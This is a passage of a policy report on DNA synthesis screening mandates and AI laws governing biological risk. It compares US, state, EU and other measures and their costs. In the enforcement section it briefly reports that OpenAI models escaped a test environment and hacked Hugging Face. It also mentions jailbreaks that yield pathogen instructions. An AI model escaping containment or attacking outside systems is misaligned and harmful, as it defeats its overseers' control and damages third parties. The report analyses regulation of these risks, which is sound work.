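It is also unclear how the bill would fit with the new policy. The Commerce rules would replace earlier voluntary federal guidance, but NSTM-6 is compulsory for anyone with federal life sciences funding, so it might stay in force beside them. The bill has its own rule that recipients of federal funds may buy only from compliant suppliers. Unless the government aligned that rule with NSTM-6, suppliers would have to seek two approvals.

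### The three proposals compared

NTI describes the House bill, H.R. 10197, as bipartisan. It is probably the bill by August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, which ChinaTalk calls narrower than the Senate bill. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose requirements similar to the Senate bill's within the state, according to Gammack.

| | S. 3741 (US Senate) | H.R. 10197 (US House) | AB 1864 (California) |
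|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that make and sell DNA or RNA to people in the US, and companies that make or resell synthesizers for them | Probably a narrower scope than S. 3741 | DNA suppliers, within California |
| Who writes the rules | Secretary of Commerce, with NIST | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Testing | Audits and red-teaming at random intervals | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
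| Penalties | Court orders, loss of approved status, and damages of up to $500,000 (individuals) or $750,000 (companies) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Status in December 2026 | Not law by mid-November; lapses on January 3, 2027, if Congress does not pass it | Not law by mid-November; lapses on the same date | Unconfirmed; the two-year legislative session ended on November 30 |

NTI wants the sponsors in Congress to combine their bills. It wants the combined bill to cover resellers and sales to foreign customers, and to have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences as well as known ones.

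### Who asked for a mandate?

An open letter published on June 3, 2026, called on Congress to require screening and record-keeping. The signatories included life sciences researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The heads of three frontier AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* also lists Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, the protein designer David Baker and the cryptographer Martin Hellman.

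Few people have had the knowledge to build a virus from synthetic DNA, and the letter's signatories think AI could seriously weaken that barrier. They consider screening one of the most effective and least restrictive responses because it happens when a design becomes a physical material. They asked for the same rules for every manufacturer, and for records that would let investigators trace a dangerous molecule to its source.

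ChinaTalk points out that screening puts most of its burden on DNA suppliers and very little on AI developers. A rule that makes DNA harder to obtain may also reduce the pressure on AI companies to restrict their models. The AI companies' support for a mandate is therefore weaker evidence in its favor than support from the companies that would pay for it.

NTI reports that major US suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the entire US market, and Gammack wants national standards with real consequences for suppliers that ignore them. They have a commercial interest in such a law, but suppliers facing a collective action problem would also ask for one.

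Since June, NSTM-6 has met part of the letter's request by setting common standards and requiring records, but only for suppliers that want federally funded customers. The signatories wanted Congress to act during the current session, which ends in early January 2027.

### Objections to the bills

Critics of regulation usually say that it burdens research and small firms. S. 3741 is meant to limit that burden by allowing faster checks for universities with a good record and exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks. Other critics support compulsory screening but doubt that these bills are the right way to get it.

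Gammack supports the Senate bill and gives California credit for acting, but he objects to separate state rules because suppliers would have to follow several sets of requirements and customers could avoid the strictest by ordering elsewhere. The objection is strongest if states disagree about which sequences are dangerous or who counts as a legitimate customer. If California adopted standards close to NIST's, a supplier that sells across the country might apply them to all its customers, for the same reasons that could lead it to screen its private customers under NSTM-6.

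A law can also become outdated as the technology changes. Hopkins lists adaptability among the main challenges, along with gridlock in Congress and the limits of US jurisdiction. S. 3741 addresses adaptability by leaving technical details to regulations that Commerce must revisit every two years. This makes the rules easier to update but gives suppliers more opportunities to lobby for weak ones. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture.

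Gronvall's criticism of NSTM-6 also applies to the bills. Even perfect screening of synthetic DNA would leave other ways to obtain or alter a pathogen. That is a good reason to fund other defences, but it does not justify checking a university's order while ignoring an identical one from a start-up.

Timing may be the most immediate problem. NTI is aiming for passage early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Even if lawmakers passed S. 3741 that month, Commerce would have until early 2028 to write the rules. NSTM-6 is due to take full effect several months before that, so suppliers that sell only to private buyers would at first remain outside the system whether or not the bill passes.

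## What do AI laws require of developers on biological risk?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce serious risks, including biological ones. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but let them decide what to commit to in the plan. None of these laws requires a particular safeguard, such as a classifier, and none appears to cover the biological AI models that universities build.

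### The EU requires developers to reduce the risk

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model falls into this group by default if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must test the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, as *BioTIER* notes, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

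A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it must examine four kinds of risk in every such model, one of which is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set their own limit on acceptable risk in advance and go ahead with a model only if it stays within that limit. They also choose among the safeguards the Code lists, which include filtered training data, classifiers, refusals and access for vetted users only. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

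The Commission can test a model itself, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore challenge a company's own view of acceptable risk. But neither the Act nor the Code sets a minimum refusal rate. Mistral's models refused only about 10 percent of dangerous questions in the BioTIER tests, but that alone does not prove a breach, partly because some of the models may fall below the threshold.

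### Three states require a plan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes biological weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. Expert-level help from a model in making or releasing such a weapon counts if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Information already available elsewhere in a substantially similar form does not count. This exception could matter a great deal in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is already in scientific papers and a model's main contribution may be to gather and explain it.

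A large developer must publish a plan, called a frontier AI framework, and comply with it. The plan describes how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside experts and how it protects unreleased model weights. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

Suppose a company's tests show that a new model could help a biology graduate make a known pathogen. If the company committed in its framework to adding a classifier at that point, it breaks the law by releasing the model without one. But if it committed only to having senior staff review the safeguards, it can hold the review and legally release the model unchanged.

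SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reports of biological misuse may come late, because a company has to report the theft of its model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. It also doesn't have to report a jailbreak that produced instructions for making a pathogen unless serious harm follows.

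New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and is very similar to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours and requires a plan that describes the company's approach "in detail". A new state office can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York may eventually require more than California does. An earlier version would have barred a developer from releasing a model it judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The final law contains no such ban, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

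Illinois' SB 315 became law on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It is the only one of the three laws that requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law. Such an audit could catch a company that skipped a classifier it had promised, but a company that promised very little could pass.

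The White House accord of September 2026 includes biosecurity controls and outside audits that partly overlap with the legal requirements, but its signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) face no penalty under it if they break their promises.

| | Does it require a biological safeguard? | Outside check | Highest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer must reduce the risk but chooses how | The Commission can test the model | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
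| SB 53 (California) | Only what the developer's plan promises | None required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Only what the developer's plan promises | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Only what the developer's plan promises | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027; plan and audit from January 2028 |
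| White House accord | Internal controls, by voluntary promise | Outside audit, by voluntary promise | None | Signed September 2026 |

### Which models do the thresholds catch?

All three state laws apply to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU threshold. Developers of these models must publish and follow a plan only if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers of such models must still publish basic facts about them and report incidents, but the laws penalize only large developers for breaking these duties.

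xAI's Grok 4 is well above both thresholds. Epoch AI has estimated that its training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 50 times the EU threshold and five times the American one. xAI belongs to SpaceX, so its group revenue is far above $500 million. The three state laws therefore cover the company. The EU duties apply to Grok 4 as well, but xAI released it in July 2025, just before they began, and has until August 2027 to bring it into line.

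The biological AI model Evo 2 is much smaller. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of units of training data and by six. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about nine trillion DNA base pairs, according to Chan and colleagues.

6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a fifth of the EU threshold and one forty-sixth of the American one.

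| | Threshold (operations) | Grok 4 | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Covered | Not covered |
| 2023 US order, biological models (revoked) | 10²³ | Not a biological model | Above the threshold |

Evo 2 might fall outside these laws even if it were trained with more computing power, because it works with DNA and may not count as a general-purpose model. The EU Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research, and New York exempts academic AI research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Revenue is a less reliable way to separate academic from industry developers, since a large university can take in well over $500 million a year.

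The last row of the table comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the order set a computing-power threshold for reporting models, and the threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Evo 2 used about 22 times the computing power of that lower threshold, but the order was addressed to companies and might not have bound a non-profit institute. NTI warns that a biological design tool needs less computing power to become dangerous than a general language model does, and suggests that regulators also consider the amount and kind of data a developer uses.

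Some general-purpose models also fall below every threshold now in force, including DeepSeek-V3.1, which refused the fewest dangerous questions in the BioTIER tests. It uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on roughly 15.6 trillion word fragments, so the same rule gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission can designate a smaller general-purpose model as a systemic risk, but the states cannot. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the state's definitions.

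### Can disclosure ease the pressure to compete?

A company that ties its safeguards to its rivals' practice, as Anthropic partly does, needs to know what its rivals are doing, and their published plans and release reports provide some of that information. The state laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a competitor has more reason to believe a report than an ordinary press release.

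Publishing a plan also makes it harder for a company to quietly abandon a safeguard when a rival gets ahead. If it promised to test every new model for biological misuse and skips the test to release a week earlier, the state can sue. California's maximum penalty is only $1 million, which may weaken this effect. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million, or about eleven days' revenue.

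The state laws do not stop companies from competing by promising less. A company whose plan commits it to blocking 95 percent of dangerous biology questions has probably broken that plan if it blocks 90 percent. A company that promises "reasonable measures" may have kept to its plan even if it blocks only 10 percent. Punishing broken promises can therefore encourage vague ones. New York's requirement for detail and its power to write rules could reduce this problem.

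All three states also let a company change its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company with a pledge to pause in its legal framework could therefore remove it, much as Anthropic removed its own. Rivals would then learn that the pledge was gone, which might make them more likely to drop their own pledges.

Companies may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger the public, such as details that would help someone evade a classifier. Rivals then learn less about how well the company's safeguards work. An Illinois auditor could check the redacted material, but only for compliance with the company's own plan and the law.

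### Has anyone enforced these laws?

By early December 2026, neither the European Commission nor California appears to have announced any penalty under these laws. The laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

California has sued OpenAI, but over a cyberattack rather than biological risk. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). On November 16 he sued, claiming that the company had endangered and misled the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

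CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Press accounts do not mention a claim under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

The older laws may also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That could cost far more than $1 million per violation. SB 53 adds to a company's duties under other laws, so complying with it would not prevent such a suit.

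Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. The court has not ruled on this argument. If it agrees, a company might face similar claims over a false statement about its biological safeguards, even one made under a voluntary accord.

### Do the laws ask for too much or too little?

Industry groups say that such laws slow AI development without making it much safer. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent state requirements could be particularly costly for small businesses and lead some to withdraw services from strict states (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Using its own assumptions, the association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI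 adoption (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

That estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it gives little idea of what three laws about catastrophic risk would cost. The concern for small businesses is also weaker here, because few of them will ever train a model with 10²⁶ operations. The laws mainly require developers to write down, publish and follow safety procedures. For a company that already has such procedures, this probably delays a release very little, but it also adds less safety than requiring the company to meet a fixed standard.

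Other critics say that the laws mostly codify existing practice. California's and New York's laws partly support this view, since both state that the major developers had already adopted frontier AI frameworks voluntarily. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

This criticism is largely right about the companies with the strictest safeguards. The laws constrain companies more if they publish little or don't follow their own rules, and both legislatures found that disclosure was inconsistent across the industry. But a company with weak biological safeguards can comply by describing them accurately, and only public embarrassment or customer pressure would then push it to improve.

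### Can Washington override the states?

No federal statute had overridden these state laws by early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

The administration has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some conflicting state laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to displace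 state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Political pressure can work even where the legal power is doubtful. A Utah bill with the same thresholds as the three state laws died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its first version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. In November Trahan proposed changing the bill so that it would not override more protective state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,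 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a federal minimum that states can exceed. Such a minimum would still not cover most academic biology, because the bill applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

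## Can one country require safeguards if others do not?

A country can probably require synthesis screening on its own without driving much business away, as long as the rule applies to every supplier that sells to its customers, wherever the supplier is based. It would still be exposed to an attacker abroad who orders from a supplier not covered by the rule, because pathogens can cross borders. Rules on AI models are harder for one country to enforce alone, since anyone can download a model that a foreign developer has published.

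### Would business move abroad?

Whether one country's rule works depends on whom it binds. If the country requires only suppliers inside its borders to screen DNA orders, a lab that dislikes the screening questions can order from abroad, and a supplier can avoid the rule by moving its factory. The country loses business and gains little safety, because labs can still import unscreened DNA.

A rule that covers sales into the country removes both incentives. A foreign supplier that ships to a local lab has to screen the order too, so neither the lab nor a domestic supplier gains by going abroad. The US Senate bill takes this approach.

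Research itself could still move abroad, and RAND Europe includes that possibility in its study of an EU screening rule. No lab is publicly known to have moved to avoid screening, and it would be an odd reason to move, since most customers face an identity check and an occasional delay, which are much less of a burden than setting up in another country.

Heavier regulation may have a larger effect. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) says that approving a multinational clinical trial takes 113 days on average in the EU, while most competing regions decide within 60. Europe's share of the world's commercial trials fell from 22 percent in 2013 to 12 percent in 2023, while China's rose from 5 to 18 percent. The Commission partly blames slow procedures, but it also reports that US biopharma start-ups received about nine times as much late-stage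 funding as European ones. Over six years, 66 of the 67 EU biotechnology companies that went public listed outside the EU. There was no EU-wide duty to screen DNA orders at the time, so funding and slow approvals are better explanations than screening.

### What a rule on sales reaches

A large market gives a government influence over suppliers abroad. The opinion article in the Washington Examiner puts the US share of the global DNA synthesis market at 55 percent and argues that Chinese suppliers would have to meet US standards to keep selling in the United States. It does not explain whether the figure measures what American labs buy or what American companies sell, and only a large share of purchases would give Washington this influence. Hopkins also thinks access to the US market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty.

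About 150 of the world's roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA are outside the United States. Suppose one of them fills 100 orders, including 30 from American labs, and, as in the earlier examples, earns $20 per order before paying $2 for screening. Screening the American orders lets it keep 30 × $18 = $540 that it would otherwise lose, so it will comply. Screening the other 70 would cost $140 and might drive some customers away, and US law would not require it.

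Under a national law on sales, a foreign supplier can easily screen only the orders it ships to that country, because it knows where it is sending each package. Under a funding condition, it would have to find out who is paying for each order. That is harder, so screening everyone becomes more attractive. A national law may therefore do less than a funding condition to change how a foreign supplier treats its other customers, even though it covers more orders at home.

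Several things escape such a law:

- **Shipments between other countries.** A supplier in one country without a mandate can sell to a customer in another, and no American or European rule applies.
- **Exports.** Extending the Senate bill to US suppliers' foreign sales, as NTI wants, would protect more people, but US suppliers would then have to screen orders in foreign markets where their local rivals don't. The argument about lost business is strongest here.
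- **Suppliers that ignore the law.** A court can't easily collect a fine from a small foreign company with no American assets, and customs officers are unlikely to notice a tube of DNA in the post.
- **Machines already sold.** A benchtop synthesizer can make DNA for years after it leaves the factory, and its owner can resell it abroad. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* finds that neither national nor international rules deal adequately with these machines. IFP says few are in use so far and that building in controls now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later, but it knows of nobody working full-time on the problem.

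### What other governments require

None of the four governments below appears to have a general screening mandate in force.

| | Measure | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Biotech Act | Would bind suppliers in every member state | Proposed in December 2025, not yet law |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of 2024 | Voluntary | In force; ministers were considering a law in August |
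| New Zealand | Bill with screening requirements | Would be binding | Introduced; passage unconfirmed |
| China | General biosecurity law, but no national policy on screening | No general duty to screen | Some large suppliers screen voluntarily |

The **EU** proposal mainly aims to make European biotechnology more competitive, and the Commission presents screening as part of that aim. The Commission argues that differing or absent national rules raise the cost of compliance, put careful companies at a disadvantage and weaken prevention. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the proposal includes screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesizers. Sellers, including online marketplaces, would have to check who the customer is and why they need the product. They would also have to refuse and report suspicious orders and keep records for three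 years, compared with eight under the new US policy.

EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee that represents employers, workers and other groups, goes further and recommends treating products of concern like the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, with licences for the people allowed to receive them. That would move much of the checking from suppliers to a public authority, but a scientist without a licence would have to wait for one before ordering.

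The European Parliament's *European Biotech Act* explains that the Act needs the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. In June, Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported an agreement among ministers. It concerned a separate directive on genetically modified microorganisms and organ processing, according to EMJ's *Council Advances European Biotech Act Reforms*. The agreement did not cover the screening rules, which are in the main regulation.

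Disputes that have little to do with biosecurity could delay that regulation. Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) reported a disagreement over how long companies should keep exclusive rights to their drugs. Austria's federal states have warned against giving the Commission too much power, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). An industry statement from November in Metro.cz's *Biotech Act* still describes the Act as unfinished.

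The **UK** government's 2025 biological security strategy made mandatory screening a priority, according to IFP. One option is to amend existing law to require suppliers to verify that customers are legitimate and report warning signs, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The newspaper adds that the effect of British action will be limited unless the other main centres of gene synthesis act too. Britain has a smaller market than the United States or the EU, so a foreign supplier would lose less by giving up its British customers.

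China matters most for worldwide coverage because about a third of the suppliers are there. Its biosecurity law, in force since 2021, covers biotechnology research and pathogen laboratories in general. BGI and Tsingke, which belong to the international consortium, show that large Chinese companies can screen orders without a national rule, but their participation is little evidence of whether the country's dozens of smaller suppliers do the same.

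### Standards and free tools where there is no law

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2 in 2024. It sets requirements for making synthetic gene fragments, genes and genomes, mostly to ensure their quality, but also covers biosecurity screening. Companies in any country can follow the standard. It has no legal force of its own, but a buyer can require it in a contract and a government can refer to it in a law. If several governments did so, a supplier could use one screening system in all of those countries.

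A shared standard also requires agreement on which sequences are dangerous. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group of suppliers, software developers and scientists, has classified more than 1.1 million sequences for this purpose, IFP reports. Its list will need regular updates as the science changes.

Free tools such as SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism help suppliers screen orders even where no government requires it. But the Hindustan Times opinion article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that somebody still has to connect the software to the ordering system, investigate flagged orders and keep records an auditor can read. It proposes that India offer help with this work as a public service to small suppliers at home and in other developing countries. The service would be of little use unless foreign buyers and regulators accepted its checks,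 so even a voluntary scheme needs some international agreement.

A treaty would take much longer than standards or free software, which can spread without every government signing. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but still has no permanent verification system, and talks on inspections collapsed in 2001. However, suppliers can ignore standards and software, and those that most need to improve may be the least interested.

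### Would AI safety rules let China win?

In AI, the argument about losing business becomes one about national security. If American developers have to stop for tests and safeguards while Chinese developers carry on, China might build the most powerful systems first. Vice President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. A month later OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

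Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if three premises are all true.

Most of the evidence suggests that a country's lead in AI does not last. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and American companies attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Knowledge still spread through published models, falling costs and researchers who changed jobs.

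The gap on MMLU can close even if a real difference in ability remains, because scores bunch together when the best models approach the top of a test. The data also end in early 2025. Even a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI became able to speed up its own development, and past convergence does not rule that out.

**Rules slow developers enough to matter.** The evidence for this premise is mixed. Abiri cites a 2017 review that found environmental regulation generally had small effects on companies' competitiveness, but factories are an imperfect guide to AI, and Anthropic's experience is more direct evidence. Its early classifiers increased the computing power needed to answer users by almost a quarter, which is expensive but need not delay a release. Anthropic probably lost much of its lead, however, by holding back the Mythos model for about four months. The premise is therefore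 plausible for long delays but weak for filters on a finished product.

There is little direct evidence on whether winning the AI race makes a country safer, because the disasters in question have not happened. Abiri argues that deregulation would remove DNA screening, model testing and liability just as AI starts to help small groups with work that once required a state laboratory. His reasoning is strong for biological misuse, because an American lead does not stop an attacker who uses an American model. The leading country might develop vaccines and detection systems sooner, but it could do that with safeguards in place.

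China regulates its AI developers, contrary to another common assumption in the race argument. In 2023 it dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but it kept security assessments, compulsory filings about algorithms and strict rules on content. These rules are not mainly about biology, so they do not make Chinese models safe in that respect, but they show that a government can regulate its developers while they catch up with foreign rivals.

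Companies may also threaten to leave a market and then stay. OpenAI's chief executive said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if its rules were too strict, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. OpenAI later signed the EU's Code of Practice. This is only one case, but it suggests that a large market has influence over AI companies as well as DNA suppliers.

### Foreign models that anyone can download

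That influence is much weaker over open-weight models. A government can fine a foreign company that sells access to its model, or order it to stop selling, but it can't recall weights that users have already downloaded.

DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model with open weights, answered about 95 percent of the dangerous questions in the BioTIER tests. An American law requiring strict refusals would leave those answers available and block only the dangerous help from American models that foreign open models cannot yet match. If the open models were nine months behind, the law would delay access to each new dangerous ability by about that long.

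Abiri's evidence on how quickly AI spreads therefore weakens the case both for and against a country requiring safeguards alone. If rivals catch up within a year, a country gains little by abandoning safeguards to stay ahead, but its safeguards also protect it for less time. A short delay can still be useful if governments and companies use it to improve vaccines or DNA synthesis screening. Such screening has an advantage because it checks the physical order, whichever country's model helped to design it.

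### Is 80 percent coverage enough?

IFP wants more than 80 percent of companies that supply DNA or benchtop synthesizers to screen orders and customers by 2030. An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, but IFP argues that screening can also deter attackers and help the police find them. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police trace stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had it.

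The comparison with car theft supports the idea of deterrence but makes deterrence look easier than it is. A city benefits if car theft falls by half, but a single attacker who isn't deterred could cause a pandemic, and he may be more determined than a car thief.

IFP bases its goal partly on a model that it has not published in full. A simplified version with invented numbers shows what the result depends on. Suppose an attacker picks suppliers at random, and those that screen catch 90 percent of dangerous orders. At 80 percent coverage, an order gets through 28 percent of the time: 20 percent because the supplier doesn't screen, and 8 percent because screening fails. After a refusal, the police may stop the attacker or he may give up. Otherwise he tries again. If a refusal ends the plot half the time, his overall chance of getting the DNA is

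0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.72 × 0.5) ≈ 44 percent.

| Suppliers that screen | A refusal ends the plot 10% of the time | 50% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 53% | 18% | 11% |

Coverage of 80 percent does little if suppliers refuse an order and tell nobody, but it helps much more if they report attempts and the police respond. Covering the last 20 percent of suppliers also matters a great deal, since it reduces the attacker's chance from 44 to 18 percent in the middle column. IFP calls 80 percent a target rather than a threshold and accepts that some risk would remain.

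All these figures assume that the attacker can't tell which suppliers screen. If he can identify one that doesn't, his chance of success is close to 100 percent in every row except the last, where all of them screen. National laws make such a supplier easier to find in one way, because he can look up which countries don't require screening. IFP answers that he would still be taking a risk, since some suppliers in those countries screen voluntarily, but this is convincing only where many of them do.

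The goal is also hard to reach without China. If every supplier of gene-length DNA outside China screened, coverage would reach only 67 percent, and about 27 of China's 66 suppliers would still have to take part. Even perfect compliance with mandates in the United States, China and the EU would not be enough, because together they have about 69 percent of these suppliers. Some companies elsewhere would also have to screen. Short DNA strands are a further problem because a skilled person can join them into longer ones, and up to five times as many companies make them.

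However, a national mandate can be worth having long before the world reaches 80 percent. Someone who needs a package delivered to an American address can only buy from suppliers willing to ship there, and a well-enforced US law on sales could bring nearly all of them under the same rule. The buyer would then have to break customs law, find an old benchtop machine or work in another country. Each of these takes more effort and gives the police another chance to notice. The worldwide figure matters most for attackers who can choose where to work, and a single country can't do much about them alone.

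## What do mandates cost research and innovation, and how can the cost be kept down?

US rules on dangerous pathogens probably made research on them more expensive after 2001, although scientists published more of it. A legal requirement to screen DNA orders would add much less to the cost of a typical project, because it adds a check to a purchase and doesn't require a more secure laboratory. Most of the expected cost comes from suppliers' screening work and from research that scientists delay, move abroad or give up. A government can therefore save more by making the checks fast and accurate than by employing fewer inspectors.

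### What US pathogen rules did to research

In 1995 a man with ties to a white supremacist group used a forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a US culture collection. No law prohibited the purchase. Congress responded in 1996 with rules for labs that ship or receive dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, two more laws extended the rules to any lab that keeps such pathogens and required background checks on its scientists.

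In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (2010), Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues looked for side effects of the two laws. They counted papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus, which the laws cover, and on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that they do not cover. They then compared the papers with the research funding recorded in two federal databases.

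The number of papers on the two regulated pathogens rose markedly after the laws took effect, but funding rose faster. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the number of papers per $1 million, which can be used to calculate the cost of a paper.

| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
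| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on the regulated pathogens, anthrax and Ebola, had become two to five times as expensive. But *Klebsiella* papers also became about 1.5 times as expensive, with no new law to explain the increase. If costs in all three fields rose by that factor regardless of regulation, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

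The laws may not explain all of that either. Morse points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the expense of animal experiments in high-security labs. Universities were also making scientists pay more of their own salaries from grants. A sudden increase in funding can also lower papers per dollar for a while, because new groups have to equip labs and train staff before they publish. Morse helped plan the 1996 rules, so he had some reason to defend them, but these objections are fair. The headline of The Scientist's article, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, is stronger than the data support.

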